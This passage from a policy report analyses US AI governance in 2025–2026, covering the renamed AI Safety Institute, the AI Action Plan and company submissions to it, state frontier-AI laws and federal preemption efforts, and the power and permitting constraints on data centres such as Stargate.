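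The AI Safety Institute survived the repeal of Biden's 2023 order. The Commerce Department had created it inside NIST under older powers, as ARI explains, though many people assumed it depended on the order because the department announced it the day after Biden signed. Some of the companies that Biden had supposedly hampered also wanted the government to keep a body for testing their models. Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir had joined a coalition, led partly by ARI, that asked Congress to give the institute a permanent legal basis.

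On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CIO Dive quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This was an odd charge against the institute, which had no regulatory power and tested models only when companies agreed.

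Much of the institute's work stayed the same. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's 2024 memorandum had covered all three, as well as malicious behaviour by models acting on their own, which Lutnick's examples did not include. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by ARI, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

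The clearest addition to CAISI's mandate was foreign AI. Lutnick told the centre to look for "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems", and in September 2025 it reported that its evaluation had found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. Rivalry with China had become a reason for the government to keep testing AI as well as to leave American developers alone.

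In 2026 CAISI was still helping to develop safety tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of tests from Scale AI meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry. The extra S in "CAISSI" probably comes from "Super Intelligence".

By then, however, Trump had given the most sensitive testing to other agencies. In May 2026 he was due to approve a voluntary system for companies to submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had signaled support, but that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led a last-minute push against it. Trump backed off. He told reporters, "We're leading China," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that.

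This was a much more direct use of the race argument than anything in the documents that repealed Biden's order, and Trump used it against voluntary testing. He changed his mind within two weeks, and on 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a shorter version of the testing. Companies could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

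Under the new order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. NIST's director is only one of several officials to be consulted, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. Officials finished the framework in August but still hadn't published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

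The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in the Biden order he repealed. The main difference is that Biden required developers to report, while Trump's order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But Biden's reports would have given officials only a company's own account of its tests. If a company agrees to take part in Trump's system, officials can examine the model themselves, as Biden had asked the AI Safety Institute to do in 2024.

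## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the campaign against state AI laws

Trump's order of 23 January 2025 gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. Revoking Biden's order had only removed federal demands on developers, so the plan was the administration's first full account of what it wanted the government to do. The plan also gave companies a chance to ask for relief from state laws, which Trump could not remove by revoking an order.

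Vice President JD Vance described the new direction at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that countries would win the future of AI by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety." Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI, and helping workers. Vance also accused "authoritarian regimes" of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda, according to The American Bazaar.

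All four priorities reappeared in the plan five months later. Vance had therefore set much of its direction before companies sent in their advice. OpenAI and Google both quoted his speech in their March submissions to the White House.

### What companies and critics asked for

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments from 6 February to 15 March. The official archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068. Four submissions show the different ways commenters used China to support their requests.

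OpenAI's vice president for global affairs referred to China, its government or its ruling party about 36 times in 15 pages (Lehane, 2025). He used US rivalry with China to support requests on state laws, copyright, exports, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI.

Lehane proposed that companies voluntarily work with the federal government in exchange for protection from liability and from state rules on frontier model security, such as those in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed the previous September. He argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so heavy rules would help Chinese developers. The difference in enforcement is real, but how much it would help Chinese developers depends on how much the laws would slow American companies, which Lehane did not estimate.

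Lehane invoked China most dramatically in the section on copyright. He wanted the government to defend the view that training a model on copyrighted works is "fair use", which requires no permission from the copyright owners. If Chinese developers could use all this material and American companies could not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". The New York Times and several groups of authors were then suing OpenAI over this practice.

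Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) also asks for fair use and for Congress to override state laws on frontier models, much the same protection from state laws that OpenAI wanted. It mentions China only twice in 12 pages, both times in a passage about patents. Google mostly argued that a single national framework would be good for innovation and that national security was a federal job.

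Anthropic (2025) mentioned China or something Chinese six times in ten pages, mainly to argue for tighter chip controls and government testing of models. It expected "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, as early as late 2026 or 2027. It reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner was plainly malicious. Anthropic didn't ask for protection from state laws. It thought developers should have to test their models for critical national security risks if evidence of such risks emerged.

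The fourth submission came from the Open Markets Institute, a critic of the industry that campaigns against monopolies. Its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) challenges the focus on American dominance. It argues that concentration harmed innovation more than regulation did, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google held two-thirds of the world's cloud computing market. China appears only in the title of an article in a footnote.

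| Submission | References to China | Requests that reappear in the plan | Requests that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane, for OpenAI | About 36 in 15 pages | Exempting data centres from some environmental reviews; checking foreign models for back doors | Overriding state laws; protecting the use of copyrighted works |
| Google | 2 in 12 pages | Expanding the power grid; testing models with the companies' cooperation | Overriding state laws; easier challenges to bad patents |
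| Anthropic | 6 in 10 pages | Government testing; more intelligence on foreign AI projects; security standards for data centres | Controls on Nvidia's H20 chip; a target of 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 |
| Open Markets Institute | None outside the footnotes | Computing power for researchers; support for open models | Antitrust enforcement; regulating the cloud as a public utility |

Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation and how best to thwart China*, notes that the companies didn't all want the same things. They agreed most easily about construction. On exports, Anthropic wanted to tighten parts of Biden's diffusion rule, OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three tiers of countries but move more countries into the top tier, and Google said the rule might do more harm than good.

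Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* points out that many of the plan's recommendations reflect the company's submission, but the submission may not have caused them. Several companies had asked for faster permits, and Biden had already told agencies in his 2024 memorandum to speed up permits and test frontier models. Companies also had other ways to reach officials. Lehane described the administration as "incredibly accessible" in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*.

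The day before the plan came out, more than 90 labour, environmental and consumer groups launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan". AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation* quotes the institute's directors as saying that "Big Tech interests" had written the White House plan. Their criticism had some basis in the plan's competition policy. The Open Markets Institute had asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to keep pursuing large technology companies, but the plan told officials to review the FTC's investigations under Biden and drop legal theories that "unduly burden" AI innovation.

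But the plan contains no action on copyright and no request that Congress override state laws, two of the things OpenAI and Google wanted most. Trump did take up the copyright argument in his speech launching the plan, saying that companies could not be expected to pay for every article they learned from and that China wasn't doing so.

### What is in the plan

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025 as *Winning the Race*. The official summary, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, opens by claiming that America is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the policy as an attempt to stay ahead in the race with China. However, the three policy chapters name China or anything Chinese only about five times, usually referring to "adversaries" instead. They never mention AGI, which eight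 months earlier the USCC had wanted the government to acquire.

Hujber, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, gives the usual figure of more than 90 policy actions. Counting every recommendation separately in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the text, gives 103, including one that officials printed twice, word for word. Sorted by main purpose, they divide roughly as follows:

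| Main purpose | Approximate number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | 14 | Help start-ups and academics rent large amounts of computing power; fund research into new kinds of AI |
| Construction | 20 | Open federal land to data centres; train electricians |
| Adoption | 29 | Give federal employees access to frontier language models; let companies try out AI in "regulatory sandboxes" |
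| Security against China | 15 | Check where exported chips are; control the parts that go into chipmaking machines |
| Safety and evaluation | 25 | Study how models work inside; screen customers who order synthetic DNA |

These counts are only a rough guide to emphasis, because one export control can matter more than ten training schemes. Some actions also serve more than one purpose. Five of the adoption actions aim to remove "red tape", which would help companies develop models as well as sell them. Moving those five to frontier capability would bring its total to only 19, still fewer than adoption, construction or safety.

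Most of the 14 actions on capability would help scientists and academics rather than the companies building the largest models. They include automated laboratories and a proposal to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land. Frontier companies already had private money for research and mainly needed electricity and permits from the government. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order to speed up data centre permits.

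The AI Action Plan expressed more concern about how slowly Americans were using AI. It said the bottleneck was "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of models or applications. It blamed distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. The last complaint is surprising in a plan to cut regulation, and it comes close to Sullivan's argument that people are slow to use systems they don't trust. The plan called for national standards for AI in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture, and for measuring how much AI raised productivity in those fields.

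The AI Action Plan also acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer. It called for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), methods for keeping AI under control, and robustness against attempts to trick it. CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, would evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

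The plan does address safety, but its safety measures require little of frontier developers. CAISI would test their models "in partnership" with them, and nothing in the plan requires a company to test a model before releasing it. One of the firmest requirements applies to scientists, whose institutions would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers if they receive federal research money. Officials would have to enforce this rather than accept a promise to comply. The plan also included no funding, so agencies had to pay for all of its measures, including the DARPA programme, from their own budgets.

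The AI Action Plan also reflected Vance's concern about ideological bias. It called for NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risks, and for agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems were "objective". Deleting references to climate change would not obviously help the United States stay ahead of China.

### SB 1047 and the ten-year moratorium

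The industry was fighting state regulation well before Trump's return. In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors each year. The state could have sued a company whose model contributed to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

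OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. In a letter that August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they mattered so much to American competitiveness and national security. But after Wiener accepted some amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported it.

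The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He said that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He was objecting to how Wiener had written the bill, which had little to do with China.

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to Trump's budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. States could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The clause would not have replaced the state rules with federal ones.

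The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. The AI clause was a small part of the bill, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known it was there when she voted for the bill and would have voted against the bill if she had.

Senate rules made the ban harder to pass. Senators can approve a budget bill by a simple majority, but only if its provisions mainly concern spending or taxes. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband. Under his version, a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the money. Cruz had held a hearing in May called "Winning the AI Race". Like the House members who wrote the original ban, he presented state regulation as a threat to America's lead over China.

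Many of the clause's most effective opponents were conservatives who otherwise supported the bill. In late June, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors asked Senate leaders to remove the clause. They objected that it would strip states, for a decade, of the power to protect their people from AI. States had already passed laws against uses such as sexual deepfakes and political fakes. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had raised similar objections in May.

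Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws of this kind, but she withdrew a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause. Cruz voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail, so senators opposed the idea less strongly than the margin suggests.

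### The patchwork argument

The best argument for overriding state laws is that companies train one frontier model and offer it in every state, because they can't cheaply train a separate one for each. If two states make conflicting demands, a company has to withdraw from one of them or break its law. If one state is merely stricter than the others, companies may follow its rules nationwide. California legislators would then be setting rules for people in Ohio, who can't vote them out.

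Each new law also has a fixed cost, since someone has to read it, decide whether it applies and keep the records it requires. Google can spread that cost over billions of users, but a start-up with ten employees can't. State officials usually have no access to classified intelligence, and few could judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. This is why Google called regulation of frontier models "properly a federal prerogative". In a close race with China, even modest delays look serious.

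Other business groups made similar arguments. Just Security found that overriding state laws was a common theme in submissions to the White House, and that many contributors worried about a "fragmented regulatory environment". NetChoice (2025), a trade association for online companies, warned of "impossible compliance burdens" and against copying Europe's approach.

Lehane pointed to 781 AI bills in state legislatures, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) gives the same number. The count is a poor measure of the burden because most bills never become law and many of these had nothing to do with training frontier models. When the Senate voted on the moratorium, no state had a frontier safety law in force. American companies also deal with different state laws on insurance, privacy and many other subjects, usually at some cost but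 without losing whole industries to China.

A more basic objection is that the argument justifies only replacing state rules with a good national standard, whereas the moratorium would have left most of the risks that states were trying to address without any rules. A company that really wants a single standard should be willing to accept a demanding one. Lehane's proposal partly met this objection, since companies would have had to cooperate with federal testing to get protection from state laws, but he wanted participation to be "purely voluntary".

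### From funding conditions to lawsuits

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the Action Plan returned to the idea of using federal money to influence state AI laws. It told agencies with AI-related grants to consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding where state rules might make it less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to find out whether state AI laws interfered with the commission's work. The plan said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it didn't explain how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one.

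The 2025 AI Action Plan told agencies to limit AI-related funding only where a state's AI rules might make the money less effective, and only as far as existing law allowed. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes this as an attempt to revive a "soundly defeated" moratorium. That was a reasonable suspicion, although the plan was much weaker than the House's ban. Public Citizen's *Trump's AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People* goes further and overstates the provision, saying the plan made federal funding depend on states scrapping their consumer protections.

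Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn to get it through Congress. Trump wrote on social media in November that China would easily catch up if the United States had 50 sets of state rules, and Republican leaders sought to add preemption to the annual defence bill. After they failed, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025.

In the order, as printed in the Federal Register, Trump said the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. As in the order that followed the repeal, he did not name China. He complained that state laws formed a patchwork, regulated companies beyond state borders, and forced developers to build "ideological bias" into models. As an example of the last, he cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might make models give false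 answers.

Trump gave his officials four ways to act:

- **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department would set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- **Money.** The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of the money left in a federal broadband programme, and agencies could make other grants depend on a promise not to enforce such laws.
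- **Federal standards.** The FCC would consider a national reporting rule for AI models that overrode conflicting state rules. The FTC would explain when a state law requiring changes to "truthful outputs" conflicted with the federal ban on deceiving consumers.
- **Legislation.** White House advisers would draft a law for Congress that replaced conflicting state laws with a single national framework.

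The first three have serious legal weaknesses. The claim that state laws interfere with interstate commerce became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though it mostly affected farmers in other states. The FCC regulates communications, and its authority over AI models is doubtful at best. Congress normally has to authorise conditions on grants, and Trump limited the broadband penalty to what federal law allowed. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who wanted his state to regulate AI, pointed out that an executive order can't override a state law. Lehane had conceded in a footnote in March that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

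Trump tried to meet some of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. The legislation his advisers were to propose to Congress would leave in place state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. These exceptions covered only the proposed legislation, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law. Trump also wanted the national framework to ensure that "copyrights are respected", which was not what OpenAI had asked for.

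The order could have some effect even if it failed in court. A state with a small budget might drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit or keep its broadband money, and a legislator who already disliked the bill would have a convenient reason to vote against it. California and New York were much harder to deter, and most of the leading AI companies are based in California or do substantial business in both states.

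### The laws that states passed anyway

Newsom had signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, in September 2025, before Trump issued the order. Wiener wrote it after the veto, drawing on the findings of an expert group that Newsom had set up. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener left out the earlier bill's requirements for outside audits and a way to shut models down, as well as its special liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, which took effect in January 2026.

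New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order. She had first negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for developers before the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

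Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law is the first in any state to require large frontier developers to get annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

These laws form a fairly manageable patchwork. A company can meet both the 15-day and the 72-hour deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and it can use much of the same safety framework in each state. New York's revenue threshold also exempts the start-ups that Trump's order was supposed to protect. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The patchwork argument applies better to laws like Colorado's, which cover the many businesses that use AI to make decisions about jobs or loans.

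Trump's officials carried out parts of his order. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, and in March the White House published recommendations for a national law that would override many state laws. But by December Congress had not passed such a law, and neither the task force nor the threat to withhold broadband money had stopped California, New York or Illinois from regulating AI. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, many of the companies that helped defeat an outside audit requirement in California in 2024 will face one in Illinois in 2028.

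## Data centres and power as a contest with China

State and local governments can slow the AI industry without passing any law about AI, because they decide where data centres can go and issue many of the permits that the centres and their power plants need. Biden and Trump both still tried to speed up construction, presenting it as a way to stay ahead of foreign rivals. They disagreed mostly about what companies should have to do in return.

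### Biden's offer of federal land

On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). In it, he wrote that competitors were already "racing to take the lead" in developing and adopting AI, and argued that building AI at home would help keep powerful future systems away from adversaries. He did not name China in explaining the order's purpose. In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order*, Biden (2025) also placed clean energy "in the context of strategic competition abroad".

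Biden planned to lease government land to private companies. The Defense and Energy departments would each look for at least three sites for data centres that could train frontier models, and choose the winning bidders by the end of June 2025. The companies would aim to start building by 1 January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. Old nuclear sites were attractive because many already had high-voltage lines, water and plenty of space.

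In return, Biden wanted companies to supply each data centre with new clean electricity, matched to its use hour by hour, so a company could not cover its night-time use by buying spare midday solar power. Nobody could build a nuclear plant in under three years, so most companies would have had to combine wind, solar and many batteries. They could also have used gas if they captured at least 90 per cent of the carbon dioxide, which no large American gas plant was doing.

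Companies would also have paid market rent and the cost of any new power lines, followed federal standards for protecting model weights, and told the government who was investing. Officials would have considered wages and other labour standards when choosing between bidders.

The companies would also have had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to help it test models developed or run at the site. In his 2024 memorandum, Biden had only asked companies to cooperate with such tests, but now he had land to offer in exchange. The offer gave him little leverage, since a company that disliked the terms could build on private land instead.

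### Stargate

OpenAI and its partners were already building on private land in Texas. A week after Biden signed his order, Trump appeared at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank to announce Stargate. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres and other infrastructure for OpenAI, and would begin spending $100 billion immediately.

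SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The other initial investors were Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The announcement included no federal money. Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, wrote on X that the backers didn't have the money, which Altman denied.

In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) called China a competitor and promised to help "a lot through emergency declarations", especially by letting companies generate their own electricity. He also said the investments he was announcing would normally have gone abroad, "in particular, China". That claim is hard to believe for Stargate, because American export controls would have stopped OpenAI from filling a Chinese data centre with Nvidia's best chips.

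The three executives did not mention China in their opening remarks. Ellison talked about health records, and Son predicted that AGI would arrive very soon and superintelligence after it. Altman came closest to the race argument when he said he was thrilled for AGI to "get built here". In its written announcement, OpenAI promised to "secure American leadership in AI" and protect national security, but it did not name China either. The press gave the rivalry more prominence, as in Defense One's *Industry launches $100B AI-infrastructure effort to keep ahead of China* (2025).

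Son told Trump that the partners would not have decided to go ahead "unless you won". But Ellison had said a few minutes earlier that the first buildings were already under construction in Abilene, Texas. Workers had begun clearing the site by the end of May 2024, five months before the election, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which draws on satellite images and public filings. Trump's victory may have persuaded Son to commit more money, but it can't explain the decision to build in Abilene.

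### The energy emergency and the permitting order

The day before the Stargate event, Trump declared a national energy emergency. In the White House's *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), he blamed Biden's policies for high prices and an unreliable grid, and told agencies to use any lawful emergency powers to get energy projects approved. He warned of "hostile foreign actors" and of rising demand from "the next generation of technology", but did not mention China or AI. He extended the emergency a year later in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026).

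Trump's definition of energy covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat and hydropower, but leaves out wind and solar. This is hard to reconcile with a race to build, because solar panels and batteries made up about four-fifths of the capacity that American companies added to the grid in 2024, and developers can often install them sooner than they can get a large gas turbine. Data centres run all night, so solar would need many batteries or another source of power alongside it. That is a good reason to build gas and nuclear plants too, but it doesn't justify leaving solar out of an emergency.

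Under the emergency, the Army Corps of Engineers can use faster procedures for energy projects that affect rivers and wetlands, and agencies can shorten some endangered species reviews. The Energy Department also cited the emergency in May 2025, when it ordered a Michigan coal plant to keep running shortly before it was due to close. Keeping a plant open can prevent a shortage, but it does not add new capacity.

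On 23 July 2025, the day he published the AI Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). He wanted to "vault the United States further into the lead" in important technologies, though again he did not name China. GovCIO Media's *Trump AI Orders Call for Speed in Building Infrastructure* quotes his promise to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence".

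The order covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 75,000 homes, and many of the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that supply them. Trump told agencies to exempt more of this work from detailed environmental review, speed up permits under the clean air and water laws, and offer federal land. He also asked the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, such as loans and tax incentives. He revoked Biden's order without replacing its conditions on clean power, labour and model testing.

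The Action Plan had justified this by claiming that environmental permitting and other rules made it "almost impossible" to build such infrastructure quickly, as White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development* notes. But companies were already building data centres quickly, and federal environmental review applies to fewer of them than the claim implies. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major decisions. A company that builds on private land with private money may not need any such decision.

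Federal review matters more if the company wants government land, a government loan or a permit to fill a wetland. Gas pipelines between states and power lines across federal land also need federal approval. Trump's changes could therefore help some data centres' power supplies more than the data centres themselves. But many of the changes require agencies to amend existing regulations, which takes a long time and is likely to lead to lawsuits, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development*.

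| Measure | What it can speed up | What it can't speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's Order 14141 | Leases of federal land and permits to build on it | Projects on private land; chip production |
| Trump's energy emergency | Federal approval of pipelines, mines and power plants other than wind and solar | State permits; deliveries of turbines |
| Trump's Order 14318 | Environmental reviews, wetland permits and leases of federal land | Local zoning; most grid connections; deliveries of transformers and chips |

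The federal government has some influence over grid connections because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates transmission between states. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the commission to consider new rules for connecting very large electricity users. These could shorten connection queues, but utilities would still have to build the lines and substations.

### The "electron gap"

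Trump's officials were much more direct about China than his orders were. Doug Burgum, his choice for interior secretary, told senators in January 2025 that the country would lose the AI arms race to China without more round-the-clock power. In July 2026, Wright announced a data centre on government land and said that federal land would help "ensure the United States wins the AI race" (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026).

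Executives also cited competition with China when seeking government help with electricity. In October 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to aim for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year and warned of an "electron gap" with China. Just over a week later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, partly because its energy was cheaper. Huang, who also wanted permission to sell more chips to China, soon softened the remark.

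The electron gap is real, unlike the missile gap of the late 1950s. China added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, almost nine times the 49 or so that the United States added. Most of the Chinese total was wind and solar, which produce far less over a year than their capacity suggests. But China still added about 70 gigawatts from other sources, compared with about three in the United States, not counting batteries.

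These figures are less useful for judging the AI race. Most of China's new electricity goes to factories, homes and vehicles, and its AI companies lack advanced chips more than power. Abundant electricity helps them somewhat, because they can use domestic chips that need more power for the same work, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. American companies can buy the best chips but may struggle to find sites with enough power to run them.

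The United States could also close much of its gap with China in generating capacity without speeding up any data centre, because a company needs a large, steady supply of power in one place by a particular date. Stargate's first seven American sites were together expected to need more than nine gigawatts, less than a fifth of the capacity the country added in 2024. But new solar farms in Nevada would do little for a site in Michigan if the lines between them were full or the local utility had no spare transformer.

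### What holds data centres up

Companies' choices suggest that getting power to the site is often the main constraint. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (April 2026), a review of the seven Stargate sites, found that at least three would burn gas on site to generate electricity and avoid long waits for a grid connection. Epoch AI expected this and other design choices to save time but raise costs. Companies would have little reason to pay extra to avoid that wait if something else would delay them just as long.

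Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical power plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to operating. Data centres join separate queues as customers, so the figure doesn't apply to them directly, but both kinds of project often need the same new lines and substations. The first building in Abilene took only about 16 months from land clearing to operation. It already had a substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, that could supply it and the building next door.

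Generating power on site has its own delays. By 2025, buyers often had to wait two years or more for a large transformer, and manufacturers were booking some big gas turbines for delivery near the end of the decade. Faster federal permits don't shorten either wait, and they may lengthen the queue for turbines if many developers get their permits sooner.

States can also block a gas plant's fuel supply. Stargate's site in New Mexico depends on gas, but the state's land commissioner twice blocked its pipeline's route over water use and emissions, according to the Russian technology writer Darth Sahara (2026), in *Oracle отложила строительство газопровода для крупнейшего дата-центра стоимостью $165 миллиардов*. Oracle pushed the start back to 2027. In September 2026 it sent the site's developer a "force majeure" notice, which companies use when events outside their control disrupt a contract.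 Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, attributes the notice to energy delays.

A president's permitting order does not overrule a state official's decision about state land or a town's ban on data centres. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres despite hosting a Stargate site. Even Texas now has a moratorium on data centre approvals, although Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* predicts little effect on projects already under construction.

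### What companies had built by late 2026

Abilene was the clear success among the Stargate sites. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to OpenAI by September 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by 1 November. The site's computers can draw 824 megawatts and have about as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI puts the cost at $31.2 billion, or about 6 per cent of the $500 billion that Stargate's backers had announced. The backers were also spending at other sites, so their total spending was higher.

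OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site but moved that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent site. Construction in New Mexico was under way despite the energy problems, and in September Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected that the site would reach full capacity in late 2028.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, the only AI data centres known to be larger than Abilene were Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis and an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses. All three are on private land. It is hard to attribute any of them to Biden's order, the energy emergency or Trump's permitting order. A tax law Trump signed in July 2025 may have helped more, because it let companies deduct the full cost of chips and other equipment in the first year.

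Construction on federal land was much further behind. In April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, the Energy Department published a list of 16 possible sites. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes plans for three of the department's sites and connects them to the administration's goal of AI superiority over China:

- At Paducah, Kentucky, the department chose the investment firm Brookfield to build a 1.8-gigawatt campus on the site of a former uranium plant. State regulators still had to approve the power agreement, and the department expected construction to finish in 2031.
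- At Savannah River, South Carolina, officials had only chosen a company, Amentum, to negotiate a lease with, as World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports.
- At Portsmouth, Ohio, a SoftBank company called SB Energy planned the largest campus, beside another former uranium plant. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* gives its planned size as ten gigawatts, with 9.2 gigawatts of new gas generation.

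The department had also invited proposals for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium, but by August 2026 it was not accepting them, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. Data centres on federal land still needed customers, power and local agreement. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) describes overcoming local opposition as one of the administration's aims in using federal land.

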